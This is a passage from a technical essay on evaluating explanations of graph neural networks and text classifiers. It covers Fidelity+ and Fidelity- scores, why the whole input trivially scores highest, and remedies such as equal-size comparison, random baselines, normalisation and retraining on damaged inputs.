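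To check for the first problem, they scored the same explanations on four other measures. The search needed to remove the fewest words to change the predicted class, an average of 25% of the sentence, compared with 28% for LIME. It came close to the best method in how often removing only the top word changed the class. The correlation between a word's rank and the effect of removing that word alone was 0.44 for the search and 0.53 for LIME. Random rankings scored best on the fourth measure, which Zhou and Shah consider flawed. These results suggest that the search did not overfit to one formula. But all four measures also require running the model on incomplete sentences, so any weakness of deletion itself would affect them too.

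For the second problem, they shuffled the rankings with random noise, expecting words chosen for a single odd sentence to lose their effect quickly. The search's scores fell slightly faster than other methods' on two measures, but the search still led on the target scores even after heavy shuffling.

The third check is the most independent. Zhou and Shah randomised the labels of the reviews, planted words that revealed the new labels and retrained the model, so that it could be accurate only by using those words. When they planted a single word, the search always found it. When they planted a whole sentence in the reviews of only one class, 92% of the search's top-ranked words were planted, the best result of any method. When they planted sentences in both classes, the search scored 67% and LIME scored 72%. SHAP, another popular method, also did better than the search when the clues were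 small substitutions such as "a" for "the". Zhou and Shah attribute the weaker results to the scores not matching these kinds of evidence, since deleting words does not recreate a review of the opposite class.

Their defence is fairly convincing for the scores they chose. Optimising a score directly can produce good explanations if the score has no trivial solution, and here the ranking format removed the most trivial one. But it also removed part of the explanation, because a ranking does not specify how many words are important. Someone who wants to show a reader a handful of words still has to choose the number. If the same search could also choose the length, and maximised a single Fidelity+ score, it would return the whole sentence whenever every word supports the prediction.

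### A model that marked everything

Whole-input explanations also appear when nobody is trying to maximise a fidelity score. A self-explaining GNN selects a subgraph as its explanation and then predicts from that subgraph. In *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them*, Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026) trained several such models in the usual way, including GSAT. One of their datasets, SST2P, consists of short texts labelled by sentiment, with words as nodes and an extra comma and full stop added to every graph.

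GSAT gives each node a relevance score between 0 and 1, and Azzolin and colleagues counted nodes above 0.9 as part of the explanation. GSAT's training loss includes a term that pulls the scores towards a preset value, here 0.7, but on SST2P they still bunched near 1 in all five training runs, so the explanation was the entire graph.

Azzolin and colleagues then applied three tests of sufficiency, each of which rejects an explanation if changing the unmarked part of the graph can change the prediction. Fidelity- deletes the unmarked part, and its variant RFid- deletes random edges from it. Their own Extension Sufficiency Test (EST) keeps the explanation and tries many random selections of the remaining nodes and edges. All three tests rejected 0% of GSAT's explanations, because an explanation that covers the whole graph leaves nothing to change.

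Another self-explaining model in the same experiment, SMGNN, was about as accurate as GSAT (83% and 84%) and consistently marked emotional words, such as "worst" and "preachy", as a reader would want. The tests rejected between 1.7% and 4.4% of its explanations. Anyone who chose between the two models by these results would pick GSAT, even though its explanations don't show which words mattered.

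GSAT's training used none of the three tests, so this is not gaming. Azzolin and colleagues call GSAT's explanations trivially sufficient, and they acknowledge that EST cannot detect irrelevant elements alongside relevant ones.

### Who chooses the settings

The people who produce an explanation may also certify it. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) considers a provider whose interests conflict with those of the person receiving the explanation, as a lender's might with a rejected applicant's. Such a provider wants an accurate model and explanations that neither the applicant nor an examiner can contest. The paper argues that explanations are ambiguous enough to allow this, even if the provider doesn't optimise against any particular explanation method.

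Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*, extend this argument to faithfulness scores, which depend on which changes to the input are allowed and how their effect is measured. They prove that, for some models and graphs, choosing different allowed changes can move the score of the same explanation across its entire range. A bank could therefore choose settings that give its explanations high scores and not disclose those settings. They also prove that adding irrelevant edges to an explanation leaves Fidelity+ unchanged, so a bank could pad its explanations without lowering their scores. It could even mark every field of a loan application as the explanation, report a high Fidelity+ and give the applicant no particular reason to dispute.

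Neither paper documents a lender actually doing any of this, but researchers have shown that the necessary manipulations work. Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, compared three methods for explaining image classifiers: LRP, Saliency and KernelSHAP. They deleted pixels from each image in steps, starting with those the method ranked highest, and measured the area under the curve of the model's output, where a lower area indicates a better explanation. They used only settings that are common in the literature: three step sizes, three ways of replacing pixels, and optional normalisation of the importance values.

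On PneumoniaMNIST, a chest X-ray dataset, choosing among these 18 combinations of settings was enough to put any of the three methods first. With one combination, LRP came first with 43.5 (lower is better), followed by KernelSHAP with 45.3 and Saliency with 47.4. With another, KernelSHAP came first with 19.6 and LRP came last with 26.4. On ImageNet, however, Saliency came first whichever method Wickstrøm and colleagues tried to favour. They suggest averaging each method's rank over all reasonable settings, which leaves less room for manipulation but requires someone to decide which settings are reasonable.

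A provider who controls the model can also raise the scores by altering the model. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, wrapped text classifiers in a program that detects when words are missing and changes the model's confidence accordingly. Predictions and explanations for complete texts stayed the same. On film reviews, the comprehensiveness of one set of explanations rose from 0.18 to 0.89. The score for randomly chosen words rose from 0.01 to 0.65, above the 0.38 that LIME scored on the unaltered model.

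Azzolin and colleagues (2025) conclude that providers must disclose the settings behind their scores. An examiner could then repeat the test with other settings, which would help them spot the kind of selection that Wickstrøm and colleagues demonstrated. Disclosure would not expose a wrapper like the one Hsia and colleagues built, which inflates the scores under standard settings. An examiner would have to inspect the model itself to find it.

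## The case for bringing size into the evaluation

Defenders of Fidelity+ can reply that the whole input's top score comes from misusing the measure. Fidelity+ compares explanations of the same size, and comparing an entire molecule with three of its atoms was never fair. Yuan and colleagues gave this advice in the survey that named the score. They noticed that raising the cut-off on a soft mask marks fewer elements and tends to lower Fidelity+, so they recommended comparing methods only at the same sparsity:

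Sparsity = 1 − (number of marked elements / number of elements)

A molecule of 30 atoms has 4,060 possible explanations that mark three atoms, and Fidelity+ can rank them. Only one explanation marks all 30, so every method that marks the whole molecule gets the same score, and Fidelity+ can't distinguish between them.

The score can work well for smaller explanations. In the earlier four-feature model, with weights of 3, 1, 0 and 0, the two relevant features together score 0.762, the same as the whole input, while the other five pairs score 0.612, 0.150 or 0. The correct explanation therefore scores highest among explanations of its size.

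### Comparing methods at several sizes

Comparing methods at a single size might happen to favor one of them, so Yuan and colleagues plotted Fidelity+ against sparsity for each method on six datasets. SubgraphX consistently scored highest, so its lead did not depend on which size was chosen.

Comparing explanations of equal size is now common practice. *FSX* (2026) fixes the sparsity before comparing Fidelity+, and *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) compares methods at matched sparsity. For text, DeYoung and colleagues' averages over the top 1% to 50% of words serve the same purpose. No explanation in that average can cover the whole text, and a method scores well only if it ranks the influential words early.

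*Towards Faithful Graph Explanations with Synergistic Edge Effects via Granular Balls* (2026) averages fidelity over several sparsity levels and also measures how far the score at each level is from the average, treating a smaller distance as better stability. The stability measure needs care, because a method that scored 0 at every level would be perfectly stable. Fidelity+ also tends to rise with explanation size, so even a good method will usually show some variation.

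### Random explanations as a reference

Matching sizes makes scores comparable, but it doesn't show whether any of them is good. In Yuan and colleagues' results for explanations that marked 30% of the graph, GNNExplainer scored 0.497 on BA-2Motifs, barely above the 0.490 that random explanations scored. Grad-CAM scored only 0.241 on a dataset of film-review sentences, but random explanations scored 0.092 there, so Grad-CAM improved more on chance.

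In *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?*, Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues (2023) made this comparison for four self-explaining GNNs on four datasets. For each explanation, they drew random subgraphs of the same size and computed the same scores. They excluded ProtGNN on the two synthetic datasets because it classified them poorly, leaving 14 combinations of model and dataset.

In seven of the 14, the model's own explanations had an average Fidelity+ no higher than the random subgraphs', and they were ahead by more than 0.10 in only three. PIGNN+T on BA-2Motifs had the highest Fidelity+ in the experiment, 0.58, but random subgraphs scored 0.56 there. Christiansen and colleagues conclude that absolute faithfulness scores can mislead. Their averages come from only five runs and many vary widely, so some of the small differences may be noise.

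*On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning* (2026) uses the same reference to compare models. It applies one explanation method, gradient saliency, to models trained in different ways, and tests whether the highlighted edges support the prediction better than random edges at the same sparsity. Three models averaged between 24 and 31 on the paper's fidelity score, and the rest averaged 14 or less.

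A random reference also removes the whole input's advantage, because a random explanation that marks everything is the same explanation. It may then seem natural to subtract the random score and compare explanations of different sizes. The four-feature model shows why this doesn't settle the question of size:

| Features marked | Best Fidelity+ | Average Fidelity+ of random choices | Difference |
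|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0 |

The whole input now ranks last, as it should. But the first feature alone has the largest difference, even though the model also uses the second. Random selections score higher as they get larger, so subtracting their score penalises size, and here the penalty is large enough to exclude the second feature.

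Nerini and colleagues build the random reference into a score called Pertinence. They remove elements in order of importance and check, after each removal, whether the model's output has dropped more than it does after the same number of random removals. Pertinence is the share of steps with a larger drop, averaged over many random orders. An explanation that gives every element the same weight doesn't rank them, so the whole input, used as an explanation, should score no better than chance.

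A Pertinence score of 0.5 is supposed to indicate chance, but Nerini and colleagues count ties as failures, which can push even a reasonable explanation below 0.5. They acknowledge this and still advise practitioners to reject explanations that score under 0.5. They also advise interpreting Pertinence in context, which is safer than using the fixed cut-off.

### The smallest explanation that is good enough

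A researcher can also set a required score and compare the sizes of the explanations that reach it, as Zorro does. Funke and colleagues based this approach on rate-distortion theory, the study of how few bits a sender can transmit while the receiver still recovers the signal within an allowed error. In Zorro, the explanation is the message, and the receiver has to recover the model's prediction after random values replace the rest of the input.

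The whole input always reaches the threshold, because it leaves nothing to replace and so has an RDT-Fidelity of 1. If a smaller explanation also reaches the threshold, the smaller one is preferred, because only size matters at that point. Funke and colleagues use the whole input in their proof that the search must succeed, since Zorro can keep adding elements until it has included everything.

Finding the smallest explanation that reaches the threshold is NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case, so Zorro uses a greedy search. It first scores each node with all the features available and each feature with all the nodes available, because a node without features, or a feature without nodes, carries no information. It keeps the highest-scoring node or feature. At each later step it tries the ten highest-ranked remaining nodes and the ten highest-ranked remaining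 features, and adds whichever one raises RDT-Fidelity most.

Someone still has to choose the threshold. Funke and colleagues varied it for the GCN on Cora and reported the average entropy of the masks. The typical sizes in this table are the exponential of that entropy. Validity is again the share of nodes that keep their class when only the marked elements remain.

| Threshold | Typical number of features | Typical number of nodes | Validity |
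|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 0.73 |
| 0.50 | 3.2 | 2.1 | 0.95 |
| 0.80 | 5.9 | 3.4 | 1.00 |
| 0.90 | 8.4 | 4.0 | 1.00 |
| 0.96 | 12.8 | 4.7 | 1.00 |

Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.96 roughly doubles the number of features in the explanation without changing validity. The extra features make the prediction more resistant to random values elsewhere in the input. Whether this justifies a longer explanation depends on how the reader will use it.

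The size also depends on how many random replacements Zorro uses per measurement. With 100 replacements and a threshold of 0.85, it typically marked about seven features. With ten replacements it marked about 81, and those larger explanations were worse, with an RDT-Fidelity of 0.80 when Funke and colleagues measured it again with 100 replacements. Noisy measurements probably caused the search to add features that had little effect.

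Zorro's results also show how explanation size can complicate the interpretation of Fidelity+. Raising the threshold from 0.85 to 0.98 increased the probability-form Fidelity+ for the GCN on Cora from 0.26 to 0.35. Funke and colleagues interpret such increases as a sign that Zorro added discriminative elements. But the typical number of features also rose from about seven to 15, and a larger explanation tends to score higher anyway. A comparison with the same number of random additions would have tested their interpretation.

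Nerini and colleagues apply a similar idea to deletion. Their Effective Compactness is the number of elements they have to change, starting with the most important, before the model's prediction changes. They stop at 100 because, they argue, nobody can meaningfully inspect a longer explanation. In their node classification tests, Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a baseline to the input, needed an average of 37 edge removals. GraphMask, which learns which edges a GNN can do without, needed 61.

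When removing every edge doesn't change the prediction, Effective Compactness equals the number of edges, up to the limit of 100. A node with eight edges that don't affect its class therefore scores 8, which looks better than the 30 scored by a node whose class changes after 30 removals. Reporting how often the prediction never changes would expose these cases.

### What normalisation changes

Another adjustment divides Fidelity+ by the drop that deleting everything would cause. Carton, Rathore and Tan proposed this for text in 2020, in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*. Apart from their rule of setting negative drops to 0, the formula is:

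Normalised Fidelity+ = (h(X) − h(X∖S)) / (h(X) − h(∅))

Suppose two models each give a prediction a probability of 0.95, and deleting an explanation lowers it to 0.55 in both, so the raw Fidelity+ is 0.40 for each. If the probability for an empty input is 0.50 in the first model and 0.05 in the second, deleting the whole input lowers the probability by 0.45 and 0.90 respectively. Dividing the raw score by these drops gives normalised scores of 0.89 and 0.44. Deleting the explanation therefore causes most of the drop that deleting the whole input causes in the first model, but less than half of it in the second.

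Normalisation makes scores easier to compare across models and inputs, but it doesn't solve the size problem. The whole input still scores exactly 1, because its Fidelity+ is the denominator. The normalised score is also undefined when the empty and full inputs get the same score, because the denominator is then zero. In the accuracy form, that happens for 22% of the nodes that Funke and colleagues explained with the GCN on Cora.

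Normalisation is more useful when combined with size. If a researcher plots the normalised score against the share of the input marked, every method's curve starts at 0 and ends at 1. Since all the curves meet at the whole input, a method can do better than the others only if its curve rises earlier. This is probably the best answer to the whole-input problem that equal-size comparisons can offer.

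The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) did something similar in 2025 for circuits, which are subsets of a language model's internal components. Its faithfulness score is 0 when no components remain and 1 for the complete model, and MIB measures the area under the curve of this score against circuit size. The score is closer to Fidelity- than to Fidelity+ because MIB keeps the selected components and disables the rest. The same reason for including size applies, since a circuit that contains the complete model is perfectly faithful to it but explains nothing.

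Edin and colleagues' *Normalized AOPC* (2024) uses different end points. AOPC is the average drop in the prediction over a series of deletions, as in Zhou and Shah's version of comprehensiveness. Its highest and lowest possible values differ between models, so Edin and colleagues rescale it so that the worst possible ranking scores 0 and the best scores 1. In the four-feature model, ranking an irrelevant feature second instead of third lowers AOPC from 0.579 to 0.549 and the normalised score from 1 to 0.92. As with comprehensiveness, an explanation must rank the features, so selecting the whole input gives no advantage.

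### Why the two fidelity scores cannot replace size

The default characterization score gives the whole input a high mark, as shown earlier. In GraphFramEx, Amara and colleagues define the score more generally, as a weighted harmonic mean:

Characterization = (w₊ + w₋) / (w₊ / Fidelity+ + w₋ / (1 − Fidelity-))

With equal weights, the two relevant features and the whole input both score 0.865 in the four-feature model.

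Both explanations have a Fidelity+ of 0.762 and a Fidelity- of 0, so no formula that uses only these two scores can tell the explanations apart, whatever weights it gives the scores. If the irrelevant features have weights of 0.1 instead of 0, the whole input scores higher than the other explanation, 0.877 to 0.855.

The PyTorch Geometric function for this score has arguments for the two fidelities and their weights, but none for size. Researchers still use the score, for example in *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026).

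PyTorch Geometric also has a function that computes the area under a curve, which could account for explanation size because the user chooses the horizontal axis. However, the height of the curve is Fidelity+ / (1 − Fidelity-), which increases as Fidelity- gets worse. With a Fidelity+ of 0.6, a perfect Fidelity- of 0 gives a height of 0.6, while a poor Fidelity- of 0.5 gives 1.2. Treating a larger area as a sign of a better method would therefore favour explanations that fail to preserve the prediction.

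Adding sparsity as a third term in the harmonic mean, much as ADCC does for heatmaps, would give the whole input a score of 0. In the four-feature model, the first feature alone would then score 0.724, higher than the 0.696 for the two relevant features together. A different weight on sparsity would reverse that order, so the formula excludes the whole input, but the choice between one feature and two depends on the weight.

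### How to measure the size of an explanation

Matching sizes requires a way to measure them, and researchers count different things. Funke and colleagues followed Yuan and colleagues in testing explanations that marked 30%, but they applied the 30% to nodes and features separately. An entry in the input counts as marked only if both its node and its feature are marked, so the explanation from a gradient method that ranks both covers 30% of 30%, or 9%, of the entries.

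Converting explanations from one kind of element to another causes similar trouble. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* turns edge-based explanations into node-based ones by marking the nodes at both ends of the top edges. Six edges can touch as few as four nodes, if they connect every pair, or as many as 12, if no two edges share a node. In Nerini and colleagues' measure for features, changing one feature across all of a node's neighbours counts as a single change, whether the node has two neighbours or 200.

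The same problem arises with text. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* distinguishes explanations that score single tokens (words or parts of words) from those that score pairs of tokens or interactions between longer spans. The top five pairs can contain ten different tokens, so comparing the effect of deleting them with the effect of deleting the top five single tokens would favour the pairs. A fair test has to delete the same number of tokens in both cases.

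Size is even harder to define for soft masks. Funke and colleagues scale the weights to add up to 1, treat them as probabilities p, and measure size as the entropy, −Σ p log p. Other measures are also defensible, and they can give very different results. Suppose a mask over 1,000 elements gives one element a weight of 1 and each of the others 0.001. Counting the weights above 0.01 gives a size of 1, counting those above 0 gives 1,000, adding up the weights gives about 2, and the entropy corresponds to about 63 equally weighted elements.

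Entropy also doesn't depend on the overall scale of the weights. A mask that gives every element a weight of 0.001 has the same entropy as one that gives every element a weight of 1, but multiplying an input by the first mask almost erases it. This may be why GradInput's soft masks did no better than an empty input for the GCN on Cora, even though their entropy corresponds to about 59 features.

Papers even define "sparsity" in opposite ways. In Yuan and colleagues' formula, a higher value means a smaller explanation, whereas *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (2026) defines sparsity as the average importance score of the edges, so a higher value means a denser explanation. The paper reports a model with a very good Fidelity- of 0.37% and a sparsity of 88.66% as an example of how fidelity can favour redundant explanations. A reader used to Yuan and colleagues'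 definition would think the model had marked only about a tenth of the graph.

### Which size to compare

Even when everyone measures size the same way, the choice of size can decide which method scores best, as Funke and colleagues' results for CiteSeer show. The table gives the validity of three methods' explanations when only the top half or the top 30% of each mask is kept.

| GNN | Share kept | GNNExplainer | Grad | GradInput |
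|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 50% | 0.88 | **0.95** | 0.90 |
| GCN | 30% | **0.82** | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| GAT | 50% | 0.88 | **0.97** | 0.90 |
| GAT | 30% | **0.83** | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| GIN | 50% | 0.67 | **0.77** | 0.76 |
| GIN | 30% | **0.63** | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| APPNP | 50% | 0.86 | **0.95** | 0.90 |
| APPNP | 30% | 0.79 | **0.80** | 0.75 |

On validity, GNNExplainer ranked last for all four GNNs at 50% but first for three of them at 30%. Validity is 1 minus the accuracy-form Fidelity-, so the reversal is in sufficiency. Rankings by probability-form Fidelity+ were steadier, with GNNExplainer ahead of the two gradient methods at both sizes for every GNN on CiteSeer. A researcher who reported only one size could still have found GNNExplainer either best or worst at preserving the prediction for those three GNNs. Plotting validity at every size would reveal the reversal, which an average over sizes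 would hide.

The right size also differs between inputs. In Christiansen and colleagues' version of BA-2Motifs, graphs average 30 nodes, and the shape that determines the label has five. An explanation that must mark 30% of a 30-node graph includes nine nodes, so even the best possible one contains four that have nothing to do with the label.

The gap can be much wider in real data. With the same threshold of 0.85 and the same type of GNN, Zorro typically marked seven of Cora's 1,433 features and about 276 of the 767 in a dataset of computer products sold on Amazon. A fixed budget of 30% would allow 430 features on Cora, about 60 times as many as Zorro marked, and 230 on the Amazon data, fewer than it marked. A fixed budget of ten features would be more than enough for Cora but far too small for the Amazon data.

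Amara and colleagues accept that explanations have no single good size, and use a fixed number of elements for their comparisons. For features, Nerini and colleagues recommend limiting Effective Compactness to 10% of the features when the model makes predictions about nodes and 25% when it makes predictions about links between nodes. They give no general limit for edges, because the number needed varies with how many connections each node has. Instead, they advise practitioners to set a baseline using examples from their own data. This is sensible, though two organisations could then hold the same method to different standards.

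Redundant evidence is another problem for equal-size comparisons. In the earlier example with ten sufficient sets of elements, every five-element explanation would have an accuracy-form Fidelity+ of 0, so a method that found five pieces of real evidence would score the same as one that chose at random. A tight size limit can also encourage self-explaining models to signal the class with a few uninformative elements instead of showing the evidence.

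Equal sizes don't guarantee that deletion tests the evidence, either. When Christiansen and colleagues deleted random subgraphs from BA-2Motifs graphs, PIGNN+P's accuracy fell from 100% to 50%, with no variation across runs to two decimal places. The two classes are equally common, so this would happen if the network put nearly every damaged graph into the same class, whichever part was missing.

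## The case for changing what is deleted

Results like PIGNN+P's, where deleting anything seems to matter more than which part is deleted, lead some researchers to attribute Fidelity+'s failures to the deletion step. They argue that an input with parts missing differs from the complete inputs the model was trained on (distribution shift), so the model's response may show little about how it normally works. They also argue that deletion doesn't detect irrelevant elements in an explanation, because removing them along with the relevant ones doesn't change the result.

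Most of the proposed remedies address distribution shift. They can make scores more reliable for explanations of similar size, but the whole input generally keeps its advantage. One remedy for irrelevant elements does lower the whole input's score, but it does so by making the score depend on explanation size again.

### How a damaged graph misleads the score

Deletion can give misleading scores on BA-2Motifs, the dataset of random networks with a house or a ring attached. The house is a square with a triangular roof and has six edges. Deleting the edge shared by the square and the roof leaves a five-node ring, the shape that defines the other class. Deleting all six edges leaves neither shape, and the GNN's training data contained no such graphs. An explanation that marks only the shared edge could therefore score higher than one that marks the whole house.

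Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*, tested Fidelity+ on explanations whose quality they controlled. They used BA-2Motifs, MUTAG and two artificial datasets, Tree-Cycles and Tree-Grid, where the shapes to recognise are rings or three-by-three grids attached to a tree. Starting from the correct explanation, they removed up to 90% of its edges and added up to 90% of the graph's other edges. They measured quality by edit distance, the number of changes separating an explanation from the correct one.

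A sound score should fall steadily as correct edges are dropped from an explanation. For a GCN on BA-2Motifs, with no wrong edges added, the original Fidelity+ rose at first and peaked after half the correct edges had been dropped. In one graph from this dataset, deleting the entire correct shape made the model slightly more confident, so the correct explanation scored −0.012, lower than the −0.010 for a wrong explanation ten edits away.

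To check for distribution shift, Zheng and colleagues trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and reconstructs it, to summarise each BA-2Motifs graph in two numbers. Complete graphs, explanations on their own and graphs without their explanations formed separate groups. When only a tenth of the explanation's edges were missing, the graphs fell among the complete ones. Two numbers are a crude summary, and the GNN may be sensitive to differences they don't capture, but the pattern is consistent with distribution shift.

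Amara, El-Assady and Ying (2023), in *GInX-Eval*, found similar signs for sufficiency measures. In a GNN trained on MUTAG, the internal representations of explanations taken from toxic molecules lay closer to those of non-toxic molecules. They also scored a deliberately wrong explanation, made by reversing the importance of every edge in the correct one. On MNISTbin, a dataset of graphs made from images of handwritten digits, it had by far the best score on a measure equivalent to Fidelity-.

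### Random values in place of zeros

Setting deleted features to 0 is one source of distribution shift. Funke and colleagues point out that 0 may be an impossible value in some datasets and a meaningful one in others. They also argue that an irrelevant element isn't a missing one: its value simply doesn't matter. RDT-Fidelity, the score that Zorro uses, therefore draws each replacement at random from the values that the same feature takes in the dataset. Written as a probability, with Z for these random values, it is:

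RDT-Fidelity(S) = P[ŷ(S, Z) = ŷ(X)]

Funke and colleagues also define an explanation's stability, which is high when the outcome varies little between draws. If RDT-Fidelity is p, stability is 1/(1 + p(1 − p)). An explanation that always fails has perfect stability, as does one that always works, so they rely on RDT-Fidelity itself.

Random values remove most of the credit that an empty explanation can get from a baseline that happens to favor it. For the GCN, an explanation that marked nothing scored an RDT-Fidelity of 0.15 on Cora, 0.16 on CiteSeer and 0.36 on PubMed. These scores are close to the 1/7, 1/6 and 1/3 expected from the number of classes if the new class were unrelated to the original one.

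At the other extreme, the whole input scores exactly 1, and scores tend to rise as explanations include more of the input. For GNNExplainer's masks on the same Cora network, RDT-Fidelity was 0.72 with the top 30% of elements marked, 0.86 with the top 50% and 0.98 with nearly all of them.

RDT-Fidelity measures sufficiency, so it is an alternative to Fidelity-. Fidelity+ can be adapted in the same way, by randomising the marked elements and keeping the rest. In the accuracy form, the whole input would then score 1 minus the RDT-Fidelity of an empty explanation. For the GCN on Cora, that score would be 0.85, higher than the 0.78 the whole input gets when zeros replace the features.

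Random values don't entirely remove distribution shift either. Each value is plausible on its own, but independent draws can combine words that no real document would contain together.

### Deleting only part of the explanation

Zheng and colleagues propose deleting fewer edges. Their robust Fidelity+ deletes each marked edge with probability α₁, independently of the others, and averages the drop in the prediction over 50 random draws. Robust Fidelity- keeps every marked edge and keeps each unmarked edge with probability α₂. With α₁ = 1 and α₂ = 0, these are the original scores. Zheng and colleagues use α₁ = 0.1 and α₂ = 0.9, so each score deletes about a tenth of the edges it tests.

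The table gives the rank correlation between each score and edit distance. Since better explanations have smaller edit distances, the ideal value is −1.

| GNN | Dataset | Original Fidelity+ | Robust Fidelity+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | Tree-Cycles | 0.23 | −0.99 |
| GCN | Tree-Grid | 0.10 | −1.00 |
| GCN | BA-2Motifs | −0.92 | −1.00 |
| GCN | MUTAG | −0.19 | −1.00 |
| GIN | Tree-Cycles | 0.20 | −1.00 |
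| GIN | Tree-Grid | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GIN | BA-2Motifs | −0.84 | −1.00 |
| GIN | MUTAG | −1.00 | −1.00 |

Robust Fidelity+ ranks the explanations almost perfectly in seven of the eight cases. In the remaining case, the GIN on Tree-Grid, both scores rank them exactly backwards. Zheng and colleagues suggest that this network may generalise poorly, but it classified 97% of test nodes correctly, more than the GCN's 94%. It may instead not rely on the grids in the way the dataset's designers intended. Edit distance would then be the wrong standard for judging its explanations.

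The improvement depends on deleting very little. On Tree-Cycles, the correlation for the GCN became positive once α₁ exceeded 0.2, meaning that worse explanations scored higher. Small deletions can also give correct explanations low scores when the evidence is redundant. In the earlier molecule, either of two NO2 groups can sustain the prediction. Suppose each group has two edges and needs both, and an explanation correctly marks both groups. If robust Fidelity+ deletes each marked edge with probability 0.1, it breaks a given group with probability 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. It breaks both with probability 0.19² = 0.036, so the explanation's accuracy-form score is only 0.036.

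The whole input has a perfect robust Fidelity- of 0, for the same reason that GSAT's whole-graph explanations passed every test of sufficiency.

On robust Fidelity+, the full input's score is the average drop in the predicted class's probability when the graph loses a random tenth of its edges. This is far smaller than the drop from deleting everything, but other explanations' scores shrink too. To compare explanations, we can decide in advance, with a separate random draw for each edge, whether that edge will be deleted if it is marked. The deletions for a larger explanation then include all the deletions for any smaller one inside it. If adding an edge never lowers the predicted class's probability, the larger explanation's average drop is at least as big, so the full input still gets the top score.

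The four-feature model with weights of 3, 1, 0 and 0 shows the same thing. If each marked feature is deleted with probability 0.1, the first feature alone scores 0.061, while the first two features and the whole input both score 0.076.

Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the whole graph gets trivially optimal scores and that their measures don't solve this. When calculating the correlations above, they therefore compared only explanations with the same share of wrong edges added, then averaged the results. Their evidence shows that robust Fidelity+ responds to missing correct edges, but not that it responds to unnecessary ones.

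### Retraining the model on damaged inputs

Researchers can train the model to handle the damage instead of making the damage smaller. Hooker and colleagues developed ROAR ("remove and retrain") for image classifiers. An explanation method ranks the features in every training and test input, and they delete the top-ranked ones. They then retrain the model on what remains and measure how much accuracy it loses. If the retrained model is just as accurate, the deleted features contained little that it couldn't learn from the rest.

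GInX-Eval adapts this idea to graphs. Amara and colleagues delete a share t of the edges, starting with the most important, and fine-tune the GNN on the reduced graphs, which means continuing its training instead of starting again. The score is:

GInX(t) = 1 − test accuracy after deletion and fine-tuning

They tested it on an artificial dataset, BA-HouseGrid, using the correct explanation, a random one and a reversed one that ranks the most important edges last. Without fine-tuning, accuracy fell in all three cases, even when following the reversed explanation removed only uninformative edges. With fine-tuning, removing edges in the reversed order did not reduce accuracy, but accuracy fell sharply after 10% of edges were removed in the correct order. This is good evidence that fine-tuning can separate the effect of missing information from the effect of an unfamiliar input.

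On all but one of the other datasets with known correct explanations, random deletion harmed the GNN about as much as deletion in the correct order. Amara and colleagues attribute this to correlations between edges, since randomly deleting part of the important shape can make the rest useless. Whatever the cause, a score that can't separate correct explanations from random ones is weak evidence about the quality of other methods. Amara and colleagues nevertheless use it to argue that several popular methods do no better than chance.

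The whole input does at least as well under retraining as on Fidelity+. If a method deletes everything, every training example looks the same and the retrained model can only predict the most common class. With two equally common classes, this gives a GInX score of 0.5. No other choice of what to delete should score higher, because a properly trained model can always predict the most common class regardless of what remains.

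Retraining even removes the exception for inputs that contain evidence both for and against the prediction. A model retrained on the remaining evidence learns what that evidence predicts, so it should do no worse with only the opposing evidence than with none.

In practice, researchers avoid the whole-input problem by deleting the same share of every input when they compare methods. This is the equal-size comparison with retraining added. Amara and colleagues note that once the share exceeds what a method has marked, the remaining deletions are effectively random, so they choose a share close to the size of the correct explanation, such as 10% for MUTAG and 30% for BA-2Motifs.

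Funke and colleagues used a version of ROAR that keeps features instead of removing them. They added up each method's feature masks over all the training nodes in Cora, kept the k highest-ranked features and retrained the GCN. With the ten features that Zorro ranked highest, accuracy was 0.72, against 0.79 with all 1,433. Keeping every feature loses no accuracy by definition, so the full input again gets the best possible result. The experiment also uses the same features for every node, so it measures which features matter across the dataset more than which matter for any one prediction.

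### Whose behaviour a retrained model reveals

A deeper objection is that the retrained model is no longer the one being explained. Hase, Xie and Bansal argue in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* that if a single trained model's confidence falls when a researcher replaces some features, the replacement unambiguously caused the fall. Asking what would have happened if the model had been trained on such inputs means asking about a different model.

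Hase and colleagues still consider distribution shift a problem, but for another reason. People expect an explanation to reflect what a model has learned from data. If a model never saw incomplete inputs in training, its response to them depends partly on accidents, such as its random initial weights. They give the example of a language model trained to classify the sentiment of single words. Replacing the word with a mask symbol always produces the same input, which never appeared in the training data. The model's prediction for that symbol affects every importance score, although the model learned nothing about the symbol from the data.

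Their solution is to change the training data. For each text, they add a copy that keeps a random 5% to 50% of the words and the original label. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points across six datasets. Researchers can then test individual explanations of the model that people will use, which ROAR doesn't allow. But the method can't help with a model that is already deployed.

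This training makes the model's response to an empty input less arbitrary. A model trained to classify texts with almost nothing left should learn to give each class a probability close to its frequency. If two classes are equally common and the model gives a complete text a probability of 0.95, the whole input's Fidelity+ would be about 0.95 − 0.50 = 0.45. This score is easier to interpret than one based on a kind of input the model was never trained on, but it is still usually the highest score available.

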